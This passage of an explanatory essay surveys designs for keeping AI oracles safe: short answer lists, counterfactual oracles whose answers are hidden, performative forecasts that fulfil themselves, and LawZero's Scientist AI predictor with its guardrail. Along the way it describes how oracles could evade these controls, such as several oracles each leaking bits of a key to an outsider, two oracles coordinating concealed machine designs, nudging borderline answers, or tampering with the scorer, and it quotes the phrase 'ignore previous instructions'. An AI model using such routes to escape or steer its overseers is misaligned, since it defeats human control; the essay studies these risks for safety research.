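where *N* is the number of companies and *r* is the rank of the one the oracle named. The best share earns 1, the second best 18/19 or about 0.95, and the worst 0. If she mainly cares about finding the winner, she can pay 1/*r* instead, which drops to 0.5 for second place. She doesn't have to explain the scoring if the oracle is clever enough to predict it, so she can even ask for something she would only recognise when she saw it.

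The list limits how much the oracle can say, but the oracle can still name the worst item on it. Alice therefore has to be willing to act on every answer she has listed. If she is investing a pension fund and one of the 20 companies makes hardware for the oracle, she should either be comfortable with a large investment in that company or leave it off the list. She also shouldn't let the oracle write the list, since it could then put its message into the options.

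This restriction excludes a lot of what people would want from a superintelligence. The oracle can pick the most promising of 50 known drugs, but it can't explain its choice or describe a drug that nobody has thought of. Alice also needs an outcome that she can score within a reasonable time, so she can't ask which constitution will serve a country best over two centuries.

Armstrong shows that Alice can still ask an oracle some fairly subtle questions when its output is limited. She could list a thousand research projects and ask which is most likely to succeed, and the answer would take about 10 bits. She then funds the project the oracle names and, for comparison, another chosen at random, and rewards the oracle if its choice does better. She can judge "better" entirely subjectively. This makes the method flexible, but it also gives the oracle a reason to pick the project that will impress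 her most, which may not be the one that does the most good.

### When the answer makes itself true

Alice reads the answer and may act on it, so the answer can affect the outcome. Armstrong considers questions safest when the answer doesn't affect the outcome. He also accepts "top-answer-preserving" questions, where the answer that would score highest if the oracle stayed silent still scores highest when the oracle gives it. With the worst questions, the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely by naming it, as the ministry's oracle could by forecasting 9,000 flu admissions.

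Armstrong demonstrated the effect with a very small neural network. The test used 26 imaginary companies, A to Z, whose average profits fell by one unit per letter. The network saw 14 of them at a time and had to name the most profitable. In one version of the test, naming a company changed its profit, adding 10 for A, C, E and so on, and subtracting 10 for the rest.

Suppose the list includes B and C but not A. If the network gives no answer, B should have the highest average profit, at 22 against C's 21. Naming B lowers its profit to 12 and makes the answer wrong, while naming C raises its profit to 31 and makes the answer right. The best policy is therefore to name C, although B would otherwise have earned more. The network was less accurate in this version than when its answers had no effect, because the best policy was more complicated to learn.

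### How short is short enough?

Alice doesn't know how long a message the oracle would need to escape. Armstrong says a very small one might be enough if the box is easy to hack. If the oracle has to win over a large group of sceptical outsiders, each with a veto, the message might have to be enormous. A cautious Alice will keep her list of permitted answers much shorter than she would like, and will then be tempted to split a big question among several oracles.

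Armstrong's example shows how this can go wrong. The key has six bits, and Alice allows each oracle fewer than 32 answers. She faces a hundred doors, one with a prize and 99 with traps. A hundred options would exceed her limit, so she asks one oracle for the first digit of the right door's number and another for the second. Each oracle then has only ten possible answers, or 3.3 bits. But Alice needs both digits before she can open a door, so neither oracle receives its reward until both have answered. Each can send Eve three of the key's six bits and collect the maximum reward. They don't have to communicate, because each can predict what the other will do.

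The remedy is to ask questions whose answers Alice can check one at a time. Suppose there are ten doors, with ten more behind each, and a sign behind the right door confirms that she chose correctly. She asks which door to take first, goes through it, sees the sign and gives the reward before asking about the next door. The next oracle's answer then can't affect the reward of the oracle that named the first door.

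In 2019 Armstrong offered $1,000 in prizes for good questions to ask oracles like this one. In *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, he split the low-bandwidth prize between Wei Dai, for an idea about predicting crime, and William_S, who suggested having the oracle criticise plans. Crime prediction needs care, because police who act on a forecast can change what happens. Another entrant, cousin_it, won $150 for finding a "bucket chain" flaw that arises when oracles' prediction periods overlap. If one oracle forecasts January to March and another February to April, the later answer arrives before the earlier oracle has received its reward. A long chain of these overlaps could presumably connect oracles that never run at the same time.

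The design assumes that an oracle optimises only for reward in its current episode. Armstrong accepts that if this assumption fails completely, there is no safety left, because successive oracles can leak the key bit by bit. If it fails only slightly, Alice can discourage leaking by shortening the list further and choosing questions with one clearly best answer. When two shares are almost certain to finish level, an oracle can send a bit through its choice between them without losing reward, but when one is far ahead, sending a signal means giving up a lot of reward now for a slight benefit later.

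### Choosing what to ask

The 2012 paper divides questions into predictions, which ask what will happen, and problems, which ask how to achieve something. A prediction can change the outcome it describes, and a solution can meet the request exactly while also doing something the asker never thought to rule out. For problems, the paper prefers narrow questions with answers that people can check and reverse, so asking for an improved bulldozer would be much better than asking for a new world economy.

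If an oracle designs a bulldozer, engineers can take the machine apart, test it in a quarry and scrap it if it behaves strangely. But nobody can test a new world economy until people are living in it, and by then the old one may be hard to restore. To design an economy, the oracle would also have to model in detail how people think and bargain, which is the same knowledge it would need to manipulate them.

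A narrow subject doesn't guarantee a harmless answer. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* warns that even an oracle for a single field could give answers that are hard to verify and serve a plan its user doesn't know about. The harm may also come from the user. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* discusses a user who appears to be defending against an attacker but receives enough information to sabotage the attacker instead. The answer to a short question about a weakness in a rival's computer network could be narrow and easy to check, and still do a lot of damage.

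### Steering with yes and no

Some critics think that none of this stops an oracle with goals of its own. Any computer program is a string of ones and zeros, so a machine limited to "yes" and "no" could in principle convey one, given enough questions. But somebody would have to ask whether the first bit is a one, then the second, and so on, and write down the answers. An ordinary user has no reason to do that, though a malicious user might, and the limit on answer length would then only slow them down.

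Steering through ordinary answers is harder to rule out than steering through hidden messages, because nobody has to decode anything. The oracle only has to favour one option whenever a question is close. Resets make it harder for the oracle to adapt this bias to what people did last time, and narrow questions limit how much any one answer can affect. If an oracle answers a thousand separate questions about bulldozers, for example, it may have little influence on anything else. But if the saved state contains the bias, each reset restores it, and many small effects in the same direction can still add up.

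## Rewarding forecasts as if nobody will read them

Short answers and resets don't remove an oracle's incentive to slant its answers. The health ministry's oracle, for example, earned a higher reward by forecasting 9,000 flu admissions. Any forecaster can gain by influencing events if its score depends on what happens after people read the forecast. A counterfactual oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer, and the ministry could use one by sealing some of its forecasts.

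### A forecast that breaks a bank

A *performative prediction* is one whose publication changes the thing it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lender who expects an applicant to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) traces the word to "performative utterance" in the philosophy of language.

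Some forecasts remain accurate after people react to them. If publishing the probability *p* makes the true probability *f*(*p*), then *p* is a *fixed point* when *f*(*p*) = *p*. There may be one fixed point, several or none.

Suppose a newspaper publishes an oracle's estimate of the probability that a bank will fail this year. If the estimate is below 0.5, depositors stay calm and the bank fails with probability 0.10. If it is 0.5 or more, they rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails with probability 0.99. Both 0.10 and 0.99 are fixed points, so the oracle can give either estimate and be right.

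The developers use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for failure and 0 for survival. Lower is better. The expected losses are:

- calm forecast: 0.10 × 0.90² + 0.90 × 0.10² = 0.09
- alarming forecast: 0.99 × 0.01² + 0.01 × 0.99² = 0.0099

The alarming forecast of 0.99 scores about nine times better because a bank run is easier to predict than an ordinary year. An oracle that minimises its expected loss will therefore publish that forecast and cause the failure.

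Checking the oracle's record would not reveal the problem. If it made the same forecast for a hundred similar banks, about 99 would fail, as forecast. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a stable predictor as one that the data it induces cannot refute. Similarly, in medicine, *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) shows that a model can still separate high-risk from low-risk patients after hospitals adopt it, even though decisions based on it are harming some of them. For example, if doctors withhold a demanding treatment from patients with a poor forecast, those patients will tend to do poorly.

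The Brier score is a *strictly proper scoring rule*, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probability. That guarantee assumes the forecast doesn't affect the outcome.

### Hiding the answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, another version of the paper on the low-bandwidth oracle, make the assumption true by hiding some of the answers. They again assume the worst about the oracle. The design works as follows:

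1. The user asks about some measurable quantity *F*, and the oracle gives an answer *o*.
2. A random draw decides whether to hide the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an "erasure" and give it a small probability, ε.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then does the user see the answer.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever sees the answer. An automated system waits for the outcome, scores the answer against it and pays the oracle.

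The reward is

*R* = *I*<sub>E</sub> × *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *I*<sub>E</sub> is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise, and *S* is a proper scoring rule. The expected reward is therefore

ε × (expected *S*(*F*, *o*) given an erasure) + (1 − ε) × 0.

The second term is zero whatever the answer is, so the oracle can't gain by influencing readers. In the first term there are no readers, so the answer can't change *F*. Under the scoring rule, the oracle therefore does best by giving the expected value of *F* in a world where nobody reads its answer. Any other constant could replace the zero, provided the oracle can't affect the draw. If it could, it might gain by making erasures more or less frequent.

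In the bank example, suppose depositors also stay calm when the newspaper prints no forecast. When the forecast is hidden, the bank then fails with probability 0.10, whatever the oracle said. The calm forecast still has an expected loss of 0.09, but the alarming one now has an expected loss of about 0.88, because it predicts a run that doesn't happen. The oracle therefore answers 0.10. When the draw allows the newspaper to print that figure, depositors stay calm and the forecast is right.

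The design removes the oracle's incentive to cause a bank run, but its answer can still cause one. Suppose rumours are already circulating about a weaker bank, which would fail with probability 0.60 if nobody published a forecast. The counterfactual oracle correctly answers 0.60, the newspaper prints it, and the depositors run, which raises the probability of failure to 0.99.

The design puts no limit on the length of an answer, so a user can ask many questions at once and add up the scores. But if something goes wrong with the reward, there is no short list of permitted answers to act as a safeguard. The automated scorer must also be secure, since an oracle that could tamper with it on the hidden occasions could earn reward without predicting anything.

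Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, explains the idea in machine-learning terms. The system keeps learning while people use it, but only from randomly chosen episodes in which nobody looks at its output.

### What hiding costs

If ε is 1%, the developers must ask 10,000 questions to get 100 that teach the oracle anything, and they get no answer to those 100. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, describe this kind of training as potentially expensive and slow, particularly because the oracle can't learn from a question until the outcome is known. A larger ε would speed up learning but leave more questions unanswered.

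A user whose answer has disappeared will want to ask again, but Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid this. If the first oracle expects the user to ask a second oracle the same question, it will predict a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. Rubi and Johannes think users would probably ask again anyway, perhaps in different words. A commenter on *Oracle paper*, Armstrong's forum post about the design, suggested having the oracle assume that all its future answers will also disappear. Armstrong replied that the oracle would then predict a world in which *n* erasures had happened in a row, which has probability ε<sup>*n*</sup> and probably contains a very frustrated user. With ε at 1%, three erasures in a row have a one-in-a-million chance. He preferred to make ε smaller and keep the ban, although that leaves even fewer scored episodes.

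The outcome must also be observable when nobody has seen the answer. If doctors ask whether a new treatment will work, somebody has to test it on the hidden occasions without knowing what the oracle said. If doctors test only the treatments the oracle recommends, the hidden occasions produce no outcome to score. The question must also be precise enough for an automatic system to judge.

The hardest drawback to avoid is that the answers describe a world in which nobody was warned. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases that leads governments to impose social distancing, which prevents many of the cases. A counterfactual oracle would forecast the unchecked wave. That forecast would help a government decide whether to act, but it would give the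 wrong number to a hospital that wants to know how many beds it will need after the government has acted.

Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated the gap with another version of the 26-company test, in which the network forecast a given company's profit. If people saw the forecast, the company earned 70% of its normal profit plus 60% of the predicted profit. When the network was trained only on hidden forecasts, its error on those fell to zero, but its error on published forecasts did not. For a company that would normally earn 6, it predicted 6 and the company then earned 7.8. The only forecast that would have come true after publication was 10.5.

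### When there is more than one oracle

Hiding one oracle's answer doesn't hide other oracles' answers. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each have a counterfactual oracle and ask it about semiconductor prices. Each oracle's forecast assumes that nobody will see it but that people will see the other company's.

A second oracle can bring the bank problem back. Suppose two newspapers each have a counterfactual oracle, and one alarming forecast is enough to start a run. If the second oracle forecasts a 0.99 chance of a run, the first scores best by forecasting 0.99 too, since depositors will run even if nobody reads its own forecast. The same holds in reverse, so both newspapers may print 0.99. They may also both print 0.10, which is just as stable. Neither oracle can improve its score by moving the pair from one outcome to the other, but the design doesn't favour the calm outcome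 either.

Rubi and Johannes conclude that the oracles would have to predict a world in which nobody can build oracles, and they say nobody knows yet how to train for this. A more modest remedy is to use a single random draw for all the oracles, so that their answers are all hidden at the same time. But every company would have to take part, including those whose oracles' answers are currently never hidden.

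Two oracles that reason about each other could cooperate to make their forecasts come true, even without communicating. Suppose separate random draws hide oracle A's answer and oracle B's answer 1% of the time each, and each oracle earns a score only when its own answer is hidden. When A earns a score, people still read B's answer 99% of the time. B could use its answer to pass on a concealed design for a machine that, once built, would make A's forecast come true, and A could do the same for B. Neither message helps its own sender, because an oracle earns nothing when people read its answer. But if the two oracles run similar programs, A might reason that B will reach whatever conclusion A reaches, so that if A sends its message, B will too.

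Armstrong's usual defence is that the reward covers only one episode. When a commenter on *Oracle paper* suggested that an oracle could keep giving a dangerous answer until somebody read it and released the machine, he replied that the episode ends before anyone reads the answer. The commenter asked whether this just assumed that the AI would "play nice", and Armstrong answered that the developers supply the reward and can, at least in theory, make it cover a single episode. This deals with an oracle that hopes to gain later, but not with the exchange between A and B, because A gains from that exchange within the episode for which it is scored.

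Another reply is to build A to treat B's answer as fixed. A then has no reason to send a message in the hope that B will do the same. But A's builders may not control B. If B is certain to send its message, and the resulting machine rewards A only for answers that contain A's half of the bargain, A has an ordinary incentive to include that half.

In a more elaborate version, A first works out what B would do if A were certain to give some harmless default answer, then chooses its best response to that. B gains nothing by sending a message to an oracle that won't help it in return, so the exchange should not happen. It might still happen if B is committed to sending the message regardless, or if A can't tell which of the two oracles it is.

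How worrying this is depends on whether real oracles would model each other in such detail and treat their own choices as evidence about the other's. The problem with the two newspapers requires only that each oracle can predict what the other will publish, so it seems the more practical concern.

### Scoring the forecasts that people read

These difficulties would matter less if a better scoring rule could keep published forecasts honest. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) examined whether a scoring rule could do this in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. They count a forecast as honest if it is a fixed point, meaning that it matches what the forecaster believes once the forecast is public.

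In the first bank example the oracle was honest, since 0.99 was correct. Often, though, an oracle can lower its expected loss by being slightly dishonest. Suppose another bank has a single fixed point at 70%, and each extra percentage point in the published forecast adds a quarter of a point to the real chance of failure. If the oracle publishes 80%, the real chance becomes 72.5%. Its expected Brier loss falls from 0.21 to 0.205, because failure has become a little more predictable, which lowers the loss by more than the inaccuracy raises it.

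Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has cases like this, even when there is only one fixed point and readers react weakly. Under fairly mild assumptions about how readers react, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

They also show that, for questions with two possible outcomes, a scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to a fixed point as anyone likes, if there is a known limit on how sharply the outcome responds to the forecast. This result doesn't cover the first bank, because its chance of failure jumps from 0.10 to 0.99 at a single point. The rule also rewards accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others, which they compare to paying a human expert millions of dollars for a forecast near two-thirds and a few cents for one near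 a half. An AI trained this way might forecast badly where accuracy earns little reward.

With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can achieve this. The unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to the forecaster's influence. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 cases with five outcomes under the Brier score, and the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.10. These were toy models with simple reactions, so the figure is weak evidence about newspapers or stock markets.

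Chan's *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) instead proposes paying the forecaster a flat fee for yes/no questions and imposing a penalty if an audit finds a false report. With a flat fee, the forecaster gains nothing from a more predictable world. Chan admits it is unclear how to impose an audit penalty on an algorithm. The auditors would also need some idea of the true probability, which the forecaster was supposed to provide.

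Developers can also change the training procedure rather than the score. They hold the observed outcomes fixed, adjust the forecast to fit them, publish the new forecast and repeat. With the first bank, if the oracle starts at 0.30, 10% of such banks fail, so its forecast moves to 0.10 and stays there. If it starts at 0.60, it ends up at 0.99. Oesterheld and colleagues think this could be safer, because the starting point determines which fixed point the oracle reaches and the oracle doesn't choose one to improve its score. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that a stable predictor can score arbitrarily worse than the best available one. That might be good for the bank's customers, because the 0.10 forecast scores worse than the 0.99 forecast.

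### Forecasting each response separately

Some questions have no fixed point. In a simplified version of the Covid example, the government imposes distancing if the forecast probability of many cases is above one half, and distancing always works. A forecast above one half then leads to few cases, and any other forecast leads to many, so every forecast is wrong. Boeken and colleagues propose asking for two forecasts, one for each thing the government might do. The pair "many cases without distancing, few with it" is correct whatever the government decides.

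This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the government's decision and nothing else influences both. Even then, ordinary scoring rules can reward a false answer. Suppose a regulator can rescue a bank, which leaves a 40% chance of failure, or do nothing, which leaves a 95% chance. She will choose whichever option has the lower forecast chance of failure. If the oracle is honest, she rescues the bank and the oracle's expected Brier loss is 0.24. If the oracle falsely claims that a rescued bank would have a 99% chance of failure, she does nothing, so that claim is never tested. The oracle is scored only on its correct forecast of 95%, and its expected loss is only 0.0475.

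Boeken and colleagues prove that the classical rules cannot solve this in general. They offer two remedies, each with its own conditions. One ties the forecaster's score to how well things turn out for the decision-maker, and the other bases the score on an unbiased estimate of the gap between the forecast and the real distribution. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) instead has forecasters compete in a zero-sum game. One can gain only at another's expense, so making the world easier for everyone to predict brings no advantage.

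### How bad a self-confirming forecast can be

A forecast that comes true may have little to do with what would have happened without it. Armstrong's *Predicting perverse donors* describes a donor who has written a charity a cheque for £1,000,000 and asks it to predict the donation. The donor then gives one pound less than whatever figure the charity names, so the only accurate prediction is zero. If the donor instead gives one pound more, up to a maximum of £2,000,000, the only accurate prediction is the maximum. The original cheque makes no difference, and widening the permitted range makes the accurate prediction more extreme, so in this sense self-confirming predictions can be arbitrarily bad.

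Armstrong concedes that real donors don't behave like this and that most self-confirming predictions probably stay fairly close to what would have happened anyway. He worries more about predictions that suggest a new course of action. If an AI forecast zero profit for a company that makes $100,000 a year, the owner might give up and so make the forecast true. A forecast of ten million might lead the same owner to stake everything on one risky project, which then succeeds because of the extra money. Armstrong also imagines a profit forecast of £192,116,518,914.20, whose digits spell "SUPERINT" if 1 stands for A, 2 for B and so on. This forecast comes true because the reader takes it as a suggestion to build a superintelligence, and does so.

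A commenter objected that a simple predictor couldn't find such forecasts because its past data would contain nothing like them. Armstrong replied that it might learn gradually, first favouring ordinary forecasts that tended to confirm themselves and gaining experience of how people react as it did so.

Whether a model chooses forecasts for their effects depends partly on how developers train it. *Joint Scoring Rules* describes two ways this could happen even if developers never deliberately train on those effects. The model might learn to search through possible forecasts and pick the one with the best expected score, or developers might produce the model by some method other than gradually correcting its errors. LawZero's Scientist AI is meant to avoid the problem by keeping the effects of its outputs out of training.

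*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) reports a related effect in language models. The study measured models' behaviour in nine evaluations, on things like giving in to pushback or misusing a tool, and asked the models to predict the results. The models' direct descriptions of themselves were almost useless, with a correlation of 0.04. Training a model on its own record improved some narrow predictions but also changed the behaviour it was predicting. Teaching a model to forecast something can therefore alter the thing it forecasts, though the study doesn't show that a model will choose a forecast because the forecast will make itself true. To test that, researchers could train one copy of a model on forecasts that people had read and another on forecasts that nobody had read, and see whether only the first learned to favour the alarming answer about the bank.

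## Training a predictor with no stake in the outcome

A counterfactual oracle learns from what happens after it answers, but only when nobody has read the answer. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) instead propose training a system on a fixed collection of records, so that nothing its answers cause can affect its training. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, founded LawZero to build this design, called Scientist AI.

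The central part of the design is a *predictor*, a system trained to give the probability that a statement is true. The other parts are a process that prepares the data and a layer of code that controls which answers people see.

### One news report, step by step

Suppose a newspaper, the *Courier*, prints the sentence "Harbour Bank cannot repay its depositors." An ordinary language model trained on this sentence would learn to produce similar ones. Scientist AI's first stage, *contextualization*, turns it into a record of who made the claim and when: "The *Courier* stated on 3 March 2026 that Harbour Bank cannot repay its depositors." This record, which Bengio and colleagues call a communication act, is true even if the report is false. Only direct measurements, the outputs of executed code and proven results enter the data as facts.

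Whether the bank can repay is now a *latent variable*, a statement whose truth nobody has observed. The Predictor should give it the Bayesian posterior probability, which is the prior probability revised in light of the evidence. If 100 of 10,000 banks like this one cannot repay, and the *Courier* would report trouble at half of those 100 and wrongly report it at 1% of the other 9,900, there would be 50 true reports and 99 false ones. The posterior probability that a bank reported to be in trouble cannot repay is therefore 50/149, or about 34%.

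Repeating the claim needn't raise that figure. If ten websites copy the story, the data gain ten communication acts that share one source. Fornasiere and colleagues give the example of an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. An ordinary model would start to repeat the claim, while a Predictor trained on contextualized records would mostly learn about the people who make it. This works only if the records identify their sources correctly and the Predictor learns which sources are independent of each other.

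A component called the Explainer suggests other statements that might account for the evidence, such as "Harbour Bank's largest borrower has defaulted". For every claim in the records, it must also include the statement that the claim is true. Training therefore always works on the Predictor's estimate of the truth as well as its estimate of what people will say. Suppose the Predictor gives the default a 40% chance, and thinks the bank has a 70% chance of being unable to repay if the default happened and a 10% chance if it didn't. The average is:

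0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.34

The user can read the intermediate statements as an explanation. Fornasiere and colleagues call the component that produces these statements the generator. They argue that its arguments can sometimes be misleading or self-serving without much harm, because a neutral estimator evaluates them. But the estimator can't evaluate a good explanation that the generator never produces.

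Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor "honest" in a narrow sense that still allows for wrong answers. Its answers should depend on the prior, the data and the kind of model it is, and never on the effects they will have.

### Releasing or withholding the answer

The code around the Predictor, called the Scaffold, determines whether the user sees the 34%. It first queries the Predictor for the probability of some harmful event *H* if the system releases the answer, and the probability of *H* if the system returns "noprediction" instead. People have to specify *H* in advance. Here it might be a run on Harbour Bank.

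The Scaffold compares the two probabilities in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Its guardrail withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of *H* by a threshold α or more. Suppose α is 0.5 and a run has a 10% chance if the system gives no answer. If releasing the answer would raise this chance to 12%, the log-odds would rise by about 0.2, and the user would get the answer. If releasing it would raise the chance to 30%, the log-odds would rise by about 1.35, and the user would get "noprediction".

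LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether a certain procedure will produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance of success at 55%. The guardrail then estimates a 30% chance that releasing this number would cause harm, so the Scaffold withholds it.

The rule assumes that giving no answer is safer. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't true in every setting, and it might not be true of banks. If depositors know that the system withholds dangerous forecasts, "noprediction" could itself start a run. The same Predictor answers the question and estimates the harm, so the guardrail isn't an independent check. If the Predictor has learned something false about bank runs, both its answer and its harm estimate may be wrong.

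### What training may not use

In *consequence-invariant training*, the effects of using a system's outputs never influence which version of the system is selected. Bengio and colleagues apply this rule to the training objective, each update of the network and the choice between saved versions. None of these may favour a Predictor because of the actual, predicted or desired consequences of its answers.

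This rules out reinforcement learning on later outcomes, such as rewarding the Predictor when banks do well after its forecasts. It also rules out rewarding answers that users approve of, since approval is an effect on the reader.

The rule about choosing between versions is the easiest to break by accident. Suppose the developers release two versions of the Predictor and after a year keep the one whose forecasts came true more often. They never rewarded either version for causing a bank run. But if one version tends to give alarming forecasts that start the bank runs they predict, it will have an excellent record, and the developers will keep it.

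The developers can still add records of what happened during the year to a larger dataset and train a new Predictor on it, as long as they treat those records like any other evidence. The Predictor can also forecast the consequences of its own answers, but the developers can't select it based on those consequences.

Bengio and colleagues also give a formal version of the rule, based on symmetry. If two possible futures are equally likely under the prior and differ only in their labels, training must treat them alike. In one example, a counter starts at 0 and moves one step left or right at a time. If the predictor gives a step to the right any probability between 25% and 75%, that becomes the actual probability. A predictor could steer the counter to +5 by forecasting "right" with a probability above 50% whenever the counter was below 5, including at 0. But left and right are mirror images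 at 0, so a consequence-invariant predictor must forecast 50% there and can't steer to +5 in this way.

The same symmetry doesn't prevent a predictor from steering the counter back to 0, because a pull towards 0 stays the same when positive and negative values are swapped. How much protection the formal rule gives therefore depends on how many symmetries the real world has. Bengio and colleagues say that they haven't analysed this and that the rule is hard to check from a system's answers.

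### Forecasts that change the outcome

A published forecast can affect the world even if training doesn't account for that effect. Scientist AI handles this by treating publication as an action whose consequences the Predictor has to forecast. The Scaffold queries the Predictor for the probability of the event if the forecast *q* were published, and repeats the query for different values of *q*.

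In the earlier bank-run example, either 0.10 or 0.99 would come true if the system published it. The Scaffold chooses between them by a written rule that people can inspect, such as preferring the forecast with the lower predicted harm, which here is 0.10. If no forecast would come true once published, the Scaffold can choose one that misses by as little as possible.

This rule openly steers the world, since it picks the forecast that leads to the calmer future. Bengio and colleagues accept that because the preference is written down where others can audit it. The Predictor only has to predict what each forecast would lead to.

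It may be hard to train the Predictor to do this well. When the system publishes 0.10, nobody finds out what would have happened if it had published 0.99. Fornasiere and colleagues say that making these counterfactual answers accurate is still an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up small artificial cases in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the data. It's unclear how much these cases would help the Predictor forecast a panic among real depositors, who may never have seen a forecast from such a system.

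### The safety bound

Training that never rewards harm might still produce a dangerous Predictor by chance. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if deploying it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of *H* by more than a chosen limit, compared with a system that never answers. Their main theorem is:

probability of obtaining a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C*<sub>bad</sub> × *R*<sub>shell</sub>

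Both factors depend on the *loss*, a measure of how far a Predictor's answers are from the posterior. The Predictors that a random starting network might turn out to be can be sorted into narrow bands of similar loss. *R*<sub>shell</sub> is the largest fraction of any band that is dangerous. Training makes some Predictors more likely than others, and *C*<sub>bad</sub> limits how many times larger it can make the dangerous fraction of any band.

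With invented numbers, the bound works out as follows:

| *R*<sub>shell</sub> | *C*<sub>bad</sub> | Upper limit on the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| 1 in 50 | 50 | 1 |

The last two rows are uninformative, because no probability can be greater than 1. In those cases the theorem gives no reason to expect a safe Predictor, but this doesn't mean that training will produce a dangerous one.

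The theorem requires some finite *C*<sub>bad</sub> to exist, which is a weak condition. If one in a million Predictors in a band starts out dangerous, training can multiply that fraction by at most a million, because at that point every Predictor in the band is dangerous. A value of a million is therefore always large enough for that band, but it makes the bound useless. The bound is useful only if the two factors are small.

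Bengio and colleagues argue that *R*<sub>shell</sub> is small using the example of a Predictor that acts as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm to 100 healthy users, the Predictor might have to approve a harmful reply at 100 points in each user's conversations. If 1% of the Predictors in a band would make any given one of these 10,000 mistakes, and the mistakes are independent, the fraction that would make all of them is 0.01<sup>10,000</sup>, or 10<sup>−20,000</sup>.

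They offer this number only as an illustration. It depends heavily on the mistakes being independent, which the theorem doesn't assume. Suppose one Predictor in 1,000 treats growing dependence on a chatbot as a sign of recovery. That single misconception could produce all 10,000 mistakes, and *R*<sub>shell</sub> would then be at least 1 in 1,000. The health ministry's fault tree had the same problem, because one fact about the oracle affected all three branches. In an appendix, Bengio and colleagues say that dangerous Predictors could be much less rare if the harmful errors happen to have little effect on the loss.

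The argument about *C*<sub>bad</sub> is that training contains no signal pointing towards the dangerous Predictors. If training favours them anyway, being dangerous must correlate with something training responds to, such as a better fit to the data. Researchers could look for such a correlation by checking whether the measurements available during training predict which Predictors in a band are dangerous.

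Nobody can calculate either factor directly. Finding many dangerous Predictors in one band would refute the claim that *R*<sub>shell</sub> is small, but failing to find them wouldn't prove it. The low-loss bands matter most for a finished system but are probably the hardest to sample, because a random network almost never predicts well.

*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's press release for the paper, describes the chance of training a dangerous system as "extremely small" under clearly stated conditions. The paper conjectures that *R*<sub>shell</sub> is small but does not yet establish this for specific scenarios. The press release therefore presents as a result something closer to one of the conditions.

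### What is proved and what is assumed

The proof of the bound is short. In each band, the dangerous fraction is at most *R*<sub>shell</sub> before training, and training multiplies it by at most *C*<sub>bad</sub>, so the average over the bands after training is at most *C*<sub>bad</sub>*R*<sub>shell</sub>. Bengio and colleagues also prove that the exact posterior is consequence-invariant. If training reached the exact posterior, they wouldn't need the bound, only a guardrail that works well enough when its probabilities are honest. In practice training never reaches it exactly, so they need the bound to cover imperfect Predictors.

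They assume the rest, sometimes with informal arguments in support:

- Contextualization separates facts from claims with few errors.
- The data are informative, and nobody has selected them in order to steer the result.
- The training objective is lowest only at the posterior, and training gets close to it.
- Latent facts like "the bank cannot repay" explain the records better than patterns in what people say, and the words keep their ordinary meaning.
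- Answers that each pass the guardrail don't add up to an unacceptable risk.
- Both factors in the bound are small.

The bound also measures danger by the posterior, not by what is true. If nothing in the data suggests a new compound is toxic, a Predictor that helps people make it doesn't count as dangerous.

Bengio and colleagues leave several other risks outside their safety argument:

- *Misuse.* Somebody might use an honest Predictor to plan an attack.
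- *Honest mistakes.* The Predictor might cause harm because it lacked data or computing power.
- *Prompt injection and other hostile inputs.* The authors expect some protection, because "ignore previous instructions" enters the system as a record that somebody wrote those words. They leave a full defence to future work.
- *Agents built on top.* A program that uses the Predictor to choose actions needs a safety case of its own.
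- *Several Predictors interacting.* The two newspapers that could each make the other's alarming forecast come true would still need a separate solution.

### Turning a move-chooser into a classifier

A sceptic might say that predicting and acting differ only in name. A programmer could rewrite a chess program that chooses moves as a classifier that gives the probability that each legal move is "the move to play". Another line of code could then play the highest-scoring move. The two programs would play identical chess, so it seems odd to call one an agent and the other a disinterested predictor.

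The answer that fits LawZero's account depends on how the classifier learned. Fornasiere and colleagues hold that a classifier's goals come from its training objective. If the developers trained it to predict the players' moves in a fixed collection of old games, training never rewarded it for winning. If they trained it on whether its own moves went on to win, they used reinforcement learning, which consequence-invariance forbids even if they call the program a classifier.

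But the first classifier can still win games once somebody connects it to a board, particularly if the old games it learned from were between strong players. Bengio and colleagues accept that a system can be an agent even if the Predictor inside it is not. They claim only that the Predictor adds no goal of its own. The instruction to play the highest-scoring move is in readable code, which makes it easier to find than a goal spread across a network's weights, but a goal written in code can still be a bad one.

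### An optimizer hidden inside
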